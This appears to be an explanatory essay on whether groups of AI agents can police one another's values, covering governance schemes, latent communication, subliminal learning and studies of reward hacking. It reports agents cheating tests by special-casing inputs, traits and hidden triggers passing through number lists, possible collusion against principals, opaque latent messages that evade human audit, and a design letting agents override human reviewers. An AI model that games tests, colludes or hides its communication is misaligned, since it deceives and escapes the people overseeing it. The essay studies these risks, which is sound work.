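# Shared values, drift, consensus and collusion in groups of AI agents

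## The idea of AI agents keeping one another to shared values

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing its actions as it goes. Most agents now in use run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to respond to text with text. Organisations increasingly run several agents side by side, and these agents message one another, write to shared files and take over work that another has begun.

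Such a group is hard to supervise because the agents can produce messages and actions faster than any person can read them. One suggested remedy is to have the agents do part of the supervision themselves, so that the checking keeps pace with the work. The agents would share one set of values, and if one of them departed from those values, the others would notice and overrule it by joint decision. Several authors have proposed such schemes, some in great detail, but hardly anyone has tried one yet.

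### How agents work, alone and together

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the results, and repeats. A system without this loop, such as a chatbot that answers one question and stops, does not count as an agent under the report's definition. Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The harness turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text for the model. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold gives the model further tools and services, including memory.

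Reid and colleagues say that agents "plan" or "collude" when their outputs would pass for planning or colluding if they came from a person, and make no claim about the agents' understanding or intent. The same caution applies to saying that agents hold values, notice a breach or cast a vote.

The simplest link between two agents is a message, which has a sender and a known recipient. A shared record, such as a file or notice board that several agents read and write, is a looser link because an agent can add an entry without knowing who will read it or when. Common memory is looser still, because the surrounding software may show a model an old entry at the start of a new task, whether or not the agent looked for it.

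Suppose a manufacturing firm runs seven purchasing agents, each buying for a different part of the business. One orders packaging, for example, and another orders laboratory supplies. All seven share a supplier file, a message board and a memory of past decisions. The firm is their principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, and it has told them not to pay any invoice without a delivery record showing that the goods have arrived.

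Now suppose that the packaging agent sees a courier's notice that a mixed shipment has left the supplier, and carelessly records the whole shipment in the supplier file as delivered. The next day the laboratory agent, whose order was in the same shipment, checks for a delivery record, finds one and pays. The goods never arrive. The laboratory agent followed the rule exactly, and the packaging agent paid nothing. An inspector who tested each agent alone, by giving it an invoice with no delivery record to see whether it paid, might well pass both. The loss came through the file they shared, although neither agent had sent the other a message.

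Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents increasingly shape how multi-agent systems behave, more than any single agent does, and that a population of agents may acquire abilities that none of its members has and no principal approved. They also sort deployments by how much common authority governs the agents. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share a platform under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. The seven purchasing agents belong to the first setting, which is the easiest because the firm can inspect, change or stop any of them. If mutual supervision cannot work there, it probably would not work among agents that have no common authority.

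### Three schemes for common values

*DPL*, a chapter by Kurishita, contains the most literal version of this hope. It proposes a safety layer (the "Dynamic Policy Layer") for large general-purpose AI models. Kurishita argues that human review is too slow for continuous oversight, does not scale, and is open to manipulation, so a "Federation of Ethical Agents" would do most of the oversight. Its members share an "Ethical Baseline", a set of principles and rules that they first draw up with human experts and then maintain themselves. The Baseline is searchable by software, and a tamper-resistant ledger keeps every version of it. Evaluation agents, each specialised in a matter such as fairness, honesty or privacy, judge the supervised model's output against the Baseline. Audit agents check the evaluation agents' decision logs, including dissents and confidence scores, for inconsistency, bias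 or collusion. The auditor role rotates so that no agent holds it for long.

The agents vote on decisions after a round of discussion. Kurishita suggests a bare majority of 51% for lesser matters, 66% or 75% for most operational decisions, and unanimity or close to it for significant changes to the Baseline. In a group of seven agents, those thresholds require four, five, six and seven votes respectively. Two stray members can therefore block the other five at 75% but not at 66%. Unanimity stops a faction from rewriting the Baseline, but it also lets a single stray member prevent the others from repairing it.

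The chapter is inconsistent about how much authority people have in this scheme. Once the system is in operation, human operators lose most or all direct access to the Federation, and human reviewers mainly advise. Kurishita allows the Federation to override a human recommendation by supermajority or unanimous vote if it gives a justification and logs the decision, but a few lines later gives the human reviewer the final say. These rules conflict when the Federation and the reviewer disagree, which matters a good deal if the Federation itself goes wrong. Kurishita counts collusion between members as one of the most significant threats and concedes that there is no perfect answer to the question of who watches the watchmen. The chapter describes a design and reports no trial of it.

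In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) propose ETHOS, a global register of AI agents on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly alter it. The register places each agent in one of four risk tiers. Agents in the "unacceptable" tier are banned, high-risk agents are audited and continuously monitored, moderate-risk agents must meet duties such as disclosure to users, and minimal-risk agents certify themselves. An agent that meets the ethical benchmarks receives a non-transferable token as a certificate. If it later breaches them, a smart contract (a program on the ledger that runs automatically when its conditions are met) flags or revokes the token and restricts the agent's further use. A purchasing agent that paid without delivery records could lose its certificate this way without a manager's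 involvement.

ETHOS only partly fulfils the hope that agents will supervise one another, because its voters are human. Governments, developers, ethicists, auditors, civil society groups and users vote on the thresholds and on whether to approve high-risk agents, with votes weighted by expertise and reputation. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge the framework's "absence of empirical validation" and suggest pilot programmes in an industry such as finance. They also admit that risk tiers may oversimplify, since an agent may belong to a swarm. In the late shipment example, a register that certifies agents one at a time could certify all seven purchasing agents and still miss what happened between them.

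The third scheme, Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026), starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides these four functions into sixteen institutions that a society of agents on the open internet should have. The top institution is responsible for continuous value monitoring. It needs a machine-readable statement of the core values, constant statistical sampling of what agents do, a review whenever deviation passes a set threshold, and a procedure for revising the values with human principals taking part. A minimal version would monitor only outward behaviour, such as shifts in how agents act, which tasks they choose or how they communicate. Agents would also carry signed declarations of conformity, which an institution could withdraw.

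In the purchasing example, the monitor might sample payments each week and call in a manager if more than one in a thousand lacked a delivery record. This seems workable, but it might miss the laboratory agent's payment, which did have a delivery record.

Ruan examined an existing system, the open-source agent framework OpenClaw and the services around it, and found public evidence for 12 of 64 governance functions. None of the 12 belonged to the institution for preserving values. This supports the claim that value monitoring is missing, but it doesn't show whether the proposed monitoring would work. Ruan also acknowledges that the architecture specifies what to build but not how to make it withstand agents or their owners who try to cheat it.

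Related schemes have not been tested any further. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a constitution with separated powers for economies of agents. It states 25 hypotheses in advance and plans runs with 200 agents, but describes these main experiments as still in progress. It reports only pilot studies with five agents, which confirmed that the set-up was feasible. For now, the case for mutual supervision therefore has to rest on evidence about its parts.

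### The argument in five premises

Writing out the reasoning makes those parts easier to find. None of the three works does this explicitly, so this section does, starting with four terms.

Drift is a lasting change in how an agent applies its values, measured against a stated reference. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) defines the narrower "goal drift" as an agent's tendency to stray progressively from its original objective. Consensus is a state in which all the sound agents in a group have settled on one decision. In the task used in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), the sound agents must reach consensus even though some members of the network may be trying to prevent it. Cooperation is acting together for a joint benefit. Collusion is cooperation that works against a principal, or against a third party whose interests the agents were meant to respect.

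The argument then runs as follows.

Premise 1: Agents can hold the same values and confirm that they do.

Premise 2: Contact between agents passes on the values and not the violations.

Premise 3: Drift can be measured, and peers will notice and report it.

Premise 4: A collective decision overrules the drifted minority and is usually right.

Premise 5: The group does not turn its coordination against its principals.

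Conclusion: A group of agents can keep its own members to the values of its principals, with people stepping in only rarely.

Agents can share a rule and still apply it differently. All seven purchasing agents can quote the payment rule word for word, but one may count a courier's notice as a delivery record while another insists on a scan at the warehouse door. A signed Baseline establishes that agents have the same text, and a certificate establishes that they passed the same test. Agreement on cases that neither the text nor the test covers is a stronger condition, and what it takes for a group to share an ethical state is a separate problem.

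The claim about contact gets the least defence. Kurishita encrypts the channels between agents, which keeps outsiders from tampering with messages but doesn't protect against a bad example set by a legitimate member. Ruan comes closer by testing every agent's behaviour before it enters a shared space and monitoring it afterwards. But a new purchasing agent learns how the firm works from the supplier file, which also contains the packaging agent's loose entry, and nothing in the file marks that entry as a lapse rather than a norm.

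Measurement and reporting can fail separately. The firm may have an excellent measure of drift that no agent consults. Or an agent may see a colleague pay without a record and carry on with its own orders, because nothing in its task requires it to report the payment. All seven agents may also drift together into accepting courier's notices. Comparing them with one another would then show no differences, and only a comparison with the firm's original rule would reveal the change.

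Voting also assumes that the agents that have drifted are a minority. Under the 66% threshold, five sound agents can overrule two that have drifted, but if five have drifted, they can overrule the two sound ones and the decision will still look legitimate. Voting therefore works only if most members are right most of the time and their mistakes don't fall on the same cases. Kurishita proposes building the members from different training data and algorithms, and perhaps even different ethical frameworks. This may well reduce shared mistakes, but it also makes it harder to ensure that all members read the Baseline the same way, which puts some strain on their common values.

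The better the other four premises hold, the more damage a failure of the premise about collusion would do. Common aims, reliable communication, a habit of watching one another and votes that bind the losers would help seven agents keep the payment rule. The same conditions would help them agree not to tell the firm about a run of missing shipments, and pressure the one member that wants to report it into going along. The three schemes differ most in how much they depend on this premise. ETHOS depends on it least, since people cast the votes, and Ruan keeps people in the process for changing the values. Kurishita depends on it most, because it lets the Federation override its human reviewers. A firm could lower the risk by sending every disputed payment to a manager, but this would bring back the slow human review that the agents were supposed to replace.

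## What it means for agents to share an ethical state

Premise 1 is that agents can hold the same values and can confirm that they do. Both claims depend on what exactly the agents have in common. A group's shared ethical state is the set of rules, priorities and moral judgements that its members hold in common, and it could take at least five forms. It could lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a text, or in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. It could also be a set of written rules, a shared record, or the judgement each agent gives when presented with a case. The seven purchasing agents could match in one of these respects and differ in another.

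### Five things that agents could share

| What the agents share | How it passes between them | What equality means | How a peer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The operator copies the file, or trains one model on another's output | Every number is the same | Compare hashes of the files, if the operator supplies them |
| Rule text | The operator puts the same text into each agent's instructions | Every character is the same | Compare hashes of the texts |
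| Memory or record | One agent writes an entry and another reads it | Both have read the same entries | Compare logs of what each one retrieved |
| Stated judgement | An agent gives its verdict in a message | The verdicts on a case are the same | Put the case to each agent separately |
| Activations | Software copies or translates them into another model | The numbers are the same, or point the same way after translation | Measure them, with access to the inside of both models |

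A hash is a short string that a standard calculation derives from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

Agents with identical weights can still have different values if their instructions differ. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary models a preference for cats without changing their weights, by adding "You love cats" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. Two purchasing agents with the same weights could likewise rank speed against caution differently because their managers wrote different instructions. It is also hard for agents to confirm that they share weights, since an agent that only receives messages cannot inspect the weights behind them and has to take the operator's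 word for which model wrote them.

Rule texts are easier to compare. Suppose all seven agents report the same hash for the file that holds the firm's rule against paying without a delivery record. A supplier then emails that its pallets reached the firm's site at 9:40 that morning. Three agents accept the email as a delivery record because it is a written statement of the time and place of arrival. Four refuse it because the supplier wants the money and a record ought to come from the carrier or the firm's own warehouse. The rule's wording allows both readings. All 21 pairs of agents match on the text, but only 9 match on the judgement (three pairs among those that accept the email and six among those that refuse it).

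The firm could add that a supplier's own statement is not a delivery record. This would probably settle the disagreement over the email, but next week the supplier may forward a photograph of the carrier's signed slip, and the agents may disagree again. Each new definition covers only the cases its writer had in mind. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the surrounding software gave the model the file, or show what other instructions the software included with it.

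The shared record may explain why the agents split. Perhaps the packaging agent retrieved three old orders on which a manager had accepted a supplier's email, while the laboratory agent retrieved none. Both have access to the same record, so a comparison of files would find no difference. A comparison of what each agent had retrieved would. (Whether agents go on to copy bad precedents from a record is a further question.)

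Stated judgements come closest to what the firm cares about, and any peer can ask for them. The firm could keep a set of fifty difficult cases, put them to each agent and count the matching verdicts. The agents would have to answer separately, since one that has seen another's verdict may repeat it. Even if they agreed on every case, there would be some doubt about whether they would agree on cases outside the set, and whether they pay invoices in line with the answers they give.

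### Exchanging internal states instead of words

If words leave this much room for interpretation, agents might do better to exchange their internal states directly, without using text. Researchers call this latent communication. Ordinarily, one model turns its internal state into text, and the next model builds its own state by reading that text.

Most methods send the key-value cache. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (a word or part of a word). The model stores these lists and uses them to generate each following token. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) pass this cache from one model, the Sharer, to another, the Receiver. After both models process the same question, a small network translates the Sharer's cache into the Receiver's format and adds the result to the Receiver's own cache. A switch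 at each layer controls whether the translation is added. The Receiver answers from the combined cache. Only the small network needs training.

When a small Receiver was paired with each of three Sharers, its average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than when it worked alone, and 3 to 5 points higher than when the Sharer wrote out an analysis for it to read. In one pairing, the exchange took 445 milliseconds per question instead of 1,596, mainly because the Sharer did not have to write anything.

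In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) remove text from the agents' reasoning as well. In one of their arrangements, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver run on the same model. Where a model would normally choose a word, each agent feeds its latest internal state back in as its next input. After a set number of steps, it passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and coding, they report up to 14.6% higher accuracy, 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and answers at least four times as fast. The accuracy gains are uneven. On an easy science test, one model scored 98.8% this way and 99.1% when its agents exchanged text.

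More recent work makes the exchange easier to set up. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) align one model's final internal states with another's input using a fixed calculation, which avoids training a connecting network. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a way to select which new parts of the cache to send.

These tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding don't show that two agents that exchange caches will judge a moral case alike, and one result in *Cache-to-Cache* suggests that the exchange does not make the models' states the same. When Fu and colleagues replaced the Receiver's cache with the translated one, average accuracy was 20.7%, roughly what guessing would give on four-option questions. When they added the translation to the Receiver's own cache, accuracy was 44.9%. The Receiver benefits from the translated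 cache but still needs its own. Fu and colleagues also describe cases in which a Sharer's misunderstanding led the Receiver to a wrong answer.

Latent communication is harder for people to monitor. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of eighteen latent-communication methods, points out that text messages also serve as an audit log and help people find faults, whereas latent messages are opaque without extra tools. Liu estimates that choosing a single token conveys at most about 17 bits, while the internal state behind it occupies more than 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of latent communication, since a text message contains many tokens and much of the internal state may hold nothing useful. But it does indicate how much two agents could exchange without anyone being able to read it. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns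 that failures become particularly hard to diagnose when nobody can observe the intermediate steps.

Suppose the laboratory agent passes its cache to an agent that releases payments, and the firm pays for goods that never came. A text message reading "the supplier emailed to confirm arrival" would have shown the manager where the check failed, but the cache would show only a long list of numbers. Each cache could come with a written summary, but then someone would have to verify that the summary matched the cache. Liu recommends latent messages for closely linked agents whose intermediate exchanges the user need not see, and text wherever people must oversee the work. By that standard, agents that supervise one another should communicate in text, because a person may later need to check their messages.

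### Traits that pass through unrelated data

However, text can also carry hidden content. A model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They told a "teacher" model to love an animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators, and trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, to reproduce them. They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a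 teacher told to love wolves, 50.4% did, in the best of the settings they tried with the model's default system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point would help. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights θ, and the teacher's weights become θ + δ, where the small change δ carries the trait. The teacher's output on any input then differs from the original model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how small changes in the weights alter the output. A small training step that reduces the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and δ is η‖Jδ‖², which cannot be negative. So the student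 moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the training data are about. If the student started from other weights, its J would differ from the teacher's and the overlap could be negative. Cloud and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their theoretical analysis of models with the same starting weights.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and the student learns nearly the same shift because it helps to reproduce the teacher's numbers. Another model represents cats by a different direction, so the shift that would help it predict those numbers may have nothing to do with cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which both models need the same internal structures linking a preference to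 small changes in the output, and those structures probably match only if the models started out alike.

This account was too strict, because a common base makes subliminal learning far more likely but is not required for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer through number lists between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was much weaker. They counted a student as affected if it preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of runs met this test, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two separate model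 families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

Researchers also disagree about how well the effect would hold up outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their experiments, it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training did so in only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues found transfer even when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Either way, the dependence on the system prompt is a problem for peer checking, because an agent might pass a test under one system prompt and show the trait under another.

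Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that traits more troubling than a preference for an animal can pass in the same way. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the model could win only by tampering with the game, then trained students on number lists from that teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its numbers did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with a man's name, so a test using only men's names would have missed the behavior. In both experiments, teacher and student came from the same base model. The chess students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

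Subliminal learning requires training, so it doesn't happen to agents that only read one another's messages. It would matter to the purchasing firm if the firm trained next year's agents on this year's transcripts. The new agents could then pick up a fault from the transcripts even if a manager had read every one and found nothing wrong.

A weaker effect occurs without training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six agents in a chain, each writing to the next. They searched for three-digit numbers that made the model favour a particular animal ("613" made it favour lions, for example), then instructed the first agent to love such a number and spread that love. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal and asked every agent for its favourite. Talking about any number could change the answers, so the fair comparison is with randomly chosen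 numbers. Compared with those, the numbers linked to lions made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name a lion, and the sixth about twice as likely. For three of the ten animals tested, the difference was still statistically significant at the sixth agent.

The effect on honesty was small. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that had made the model more truthful with numbers that had made it less truthful. The first agent correctly answered 71.8% of questions about common misconceptions with the first set and 70.8% with the second. By the third agent, the gap had shrunk to 0.4 points. The link between a number and a concept is specific to each model, so using several different models in a group should interrupt the spread. Identical weights give agents a common starting point, but they also make it easier for hidden traits to spread from one agent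 to another.

### One shared ethic or several

Whether agents should share an ethical state is a separate question from whether they can, because people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about right and wrong.

The main argument for a single ethic is that agents need one to supervise each other. One agent can accuse another of a breach only if the same standard applies to both; otherwise they just have a difference of opinion. A common ethic also lets the principal predict what its agents will do, and stops a supplier from taking a doubtful invoice to whichever agent is most lenient.

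*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, argues that one universal framework cannot meet the ethical requirements of every setting. It sorts values into three levels: macro values are ethical principles that hold across cultures, meso values belong to a nation, culture or industry, and micro values belong to a particular organisation. The higher levels constrain the lower ones. The survey also describes values as continually reshaped by practice and interaction, among agents as well as people. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed standard. If a group's values may legitimately develop, a departure from the original text could be either drift or an improvement, and comparing hashes of the text can't show which.

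A small supplier writes on a Thursday that it cannot pay its staff the next day unless the firm settles an invoice. The goods have very likely arrived, but the warehouse scanner is broken and there is no delivery record. One purchasing agent gives most weight to the workers' wages and wants to pay. Another gives most weight to its duty to protect the firm's money and wants to wait. Neither agent is malfunctioning, so a group that treated the minority view as drift would be using its fault checks to suppress a reasonable opinion. And if all the agents shared a single ethic that was mistaken, none would have another standpoint from which to object.

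The objection is weaker than it looks here, because the firm is entitled to decide how to spend its own money. An agent can tell a manager about the supplier's difficulty and still follow the rule. Disagreement between agents is more serious when they serve different principals, such as a lender and a borrower, or work across countries with different laws and customs. Somebody would have to write the single ethic for all of them, and it is hard to see who would have the authority.

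Zeng and colleagues' levels suggest a compromise in which agents share a few core values, such as honesty and obedience to the law, and each industry and organisation adds its own rules. But an agent must still decide which level a case belongs to. The supplier's plea could be a matter of fairness, which is a macro value, or payment procedure, which is a micro one. Since higher levels constrain lower ones, an agent that treated the plea as a matter of fairness could override the payment rule and claim to be following the framework.

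A narrower agreement would probably be enough for the seven purchasing agents. They could share the payment rule, a growing file of decided cases, and a duty to refer unclear cases to a manager. Each agent could check this by reading texts and comparing verdicts, without access to the others' weights or activations. The agents could then hold one another to the firm's payment policy, but this agreement is much weaker than the claim in premise 1 that they hold the same values.

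## How norms and rule-breaking spread between agents

Experiments with groups of language models show that agents pick up habits from one another without anyone organising it, and that forbidden shortcuts can spread in the same way. How far a shortcut spreads depends heavily on the model, the task and whether the system appears to have approved it. This conflicts with Premise 2, which holds that contact between agents passes on values but not violations. The purchasing agents rely on that premise whenever they consult the supplier file, which includes careless entries.

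### Conventions that nobody chose

A convention is a pattern of behaviour, such as driving on the left, that a group shares even though another would have served as well. The naming game is a mathematical model of how a convention can arise without a central authority. Each agent starts with an empty list of words for some object. At each step, two randomly chosen agents interact, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

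Suppose three purchasing agents need a word for an order that arrives incomplete. The packaging agent invents "short" and says it to the laboratory agent, which adds it to its vocabulary. The fuel agent hasn't heard that word, so it invents "partial" and says it to the laboratory agent, which now has both words. The laboratory agent then happens to say "short" to the packaging agent. Because the packaging agent already knows the word, the laboratory agent drops "partial". It then says "short" to the fuel agent twice. The fuel agent adds the word the first time and drops "partial" the second time. All three now use "short", although no step involved more than two agents and they could just as easily have settled on "partial".

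*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models settle on shared conventions. Two agents at a time each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each of the 24 agents could see its own last five games, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also converged.

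Tests of single agents did not predict which letter would win. When the choice was between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The preference appeared only once the agents had some history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, the same history led an agent to choose Q only 45.1% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulated over repeated games. An inspector who tested the agents one at a time would have found nothing. (Groups can also drift into a shared opinion by chance, which affects how much their agreement is worth as evidence.)

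Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on a letter and added committed members, which always played the other one. Among 24 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, five committed members were enough to convert the rest, whichever letter the group had started with. The number needed varied widely among the other models. One member out of 48 could move a Llama 3 group off its weaker letter, but moving it off the stronger one took six. Llama 2 needed 16 out of 24, a majority, in the harder direction. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed members.

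A persistent minority can therefore change what a group does, but these results are weak evidence about moral rules. The letters were arbitrary, the agents earned points only by matching, and all four models are now old. The purchasing agents have a written rule and a reason for it, which should make them harder to convert.

### A forbidden shortcut in the shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents would copy behavior that their instructions forbade. The preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, reports 17 experiments whose designs and predictions Vaid fixed in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of that total came from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

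Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code that treated the test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. It could also cheat by making its program return the wrong answer for the exact input in that test. This is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A similar case in the purchasing firm would be an agent making up a delivery date for a software licence because the payment system wrongly required one.

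When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the honest work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

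The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. These teams produced their own records, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may well lead its teammates to cheat too. An experiment in which Vaid controlled the record gives a cleaner comparison, and the effect of a single entry is still large. With no cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, as did 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents and 9% of gpt-4.1 agents. With one accepted cheat in it, those rates were 96%, 58% and 86%.

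Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so one persistent cheater does not always cause cheating to spread.

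### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take the accepted label as permission to cheat. Or they may learn a method from the cheat, since agents that cannot pass the test honestly now have an example of code that passes. The purchasing firm would need to know which explanation is right, because correcting the labels in the supplier file might be enough to withdraw permission, but an agent could still learn the method from an entry marked "rejected".

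Several of the experiments with gpt-5.6-luna changed one part of what the agents saw:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat, with or without a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% with, 6% without | Permission |
| An accepted cheat, alone or followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% alone, 68% with the line | Permission for the drop, method for the rest |
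| An accepted cheat, with or without its label | 96% with, 88% without | Mostly method |
| An accepted cheat, with or without the sentence about acceptance | 96% with, 81% without | Both |
| No example, or a working cheat from an unnamed source, for agents working alone | 7% without, 20% with | Method |

The sentence about acceptance provides the best evidence that permission leads agents to cheat, because agents that read it cheated more often even with no example to copy. It also explains why so many cheated in the first round of the team experiment. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the agents with the sentence worked alone and those without it worked in teams. The sentence may also have acted as an incentive, because it described what counted as success.

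The audit result is harder to explain by permission alone, because 68% of agents still cheated after they also read in the added line that the cheating teammate had been penalized. The network results are also harder to explain that way, because nothing in the networks was labelled.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always with a "rejected" label, 34% cheated. Rejection therefore does not reliably stop cheating. It is unclear how much seeing the rejected example increased cheating, because the rate among agents with no cheat in view ranged from 0% to 44% across the other experiments, depending partly on whether they had read the sentence about acceptance.

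Vaid also used a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, to detect statements that cheating was allowed in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant reading that cheating was allowed, agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The difference fits the permission account, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47). Agents also often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour.

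On these numbers, agents seem to copy cheating mostly because the examples show them how, and to a smaller but real extent because the examples suggest it is allowed. Neither reason explains why 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates whose code had failed, while none cheated when the record was empty. Those agents had seen no cheating to copy and no sign of approval, only evidence that honest work did not pass.

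### Warnings, differences between models and honest success

A warning from another agent could reduce cheating. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, the number of cheaters fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In the networks, the share of cheaters was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

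However, timing mattered. When the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. Where the message appeared also mattered. A note in the record from an honest agent that had abandoned the task made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, against 81 without it). If the laboratory agent noticed an invented delivery date, it would probably do more good by messaging its colleagues before the payment cleared than by adding a comment to the supplier file. It would also need a way to act on the problem. The agents that reported cheating in a Google DeepMind research swarm had no such means.

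Vaid found that the habit carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Ending a conversation may therefore remove much of the effect, as long as the new agent does not open a record with the original cheat in it.

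Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different ranking in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models until these learned to make test software report a pass without solving the problem. They then gave ordinary models several of the small models' passing submissions, written for other tasks, as reference material. With three to ten references from one small model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its own submissions, and GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%.

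The two rankings don't directly contradict each other, because no commercial model appears in both studies and the cheats were of different kinds, but they undermine any claim that one company's models are generally immune. The same model could also behave quite differently when the details changed. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was only 15% to 19% when the source used a different trick. Once GPT-5.5 could revise its code after seeing it fail, it cheated in roughly 15% to 25% of the tasks it had failed at first. A firm that tested its agents on one attempt and one kind of cheat could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

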